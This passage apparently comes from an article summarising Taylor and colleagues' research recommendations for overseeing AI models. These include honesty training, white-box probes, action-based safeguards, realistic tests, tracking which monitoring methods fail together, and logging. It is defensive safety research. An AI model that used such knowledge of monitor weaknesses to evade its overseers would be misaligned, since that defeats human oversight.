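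The recommendations also include fallbacks in case preservation fails. In Taylor's summary, the priorities include training models to be honest, scaling up practical white-box methods such as probes while developing more ambitious ones, improving safeguards that rely only on actions, and making tests more like real use. Researchers would do most of this work on current models, but little of it requires the model to reason in text.

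Meanwhile, developers should state which properties each safety claim relies on, measure those properties, and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". They should also apply existing methods properly. Taylor and colleagues think this could probably have prevented some past oversight failures.

Taylor personally suggests that researchers measure whether a model's internal concepts drift during RL, and whether this makes it harder to fit white-box tools afterwards. Taylor also suggests finding out which monitoring methods tend to fail together, since a fallback is of little use if it fails along with the method it replaces. Taylor thinks incident response and logging are neglected too. Records of what a system did would be useful after an accident, whatever the system's architecture.
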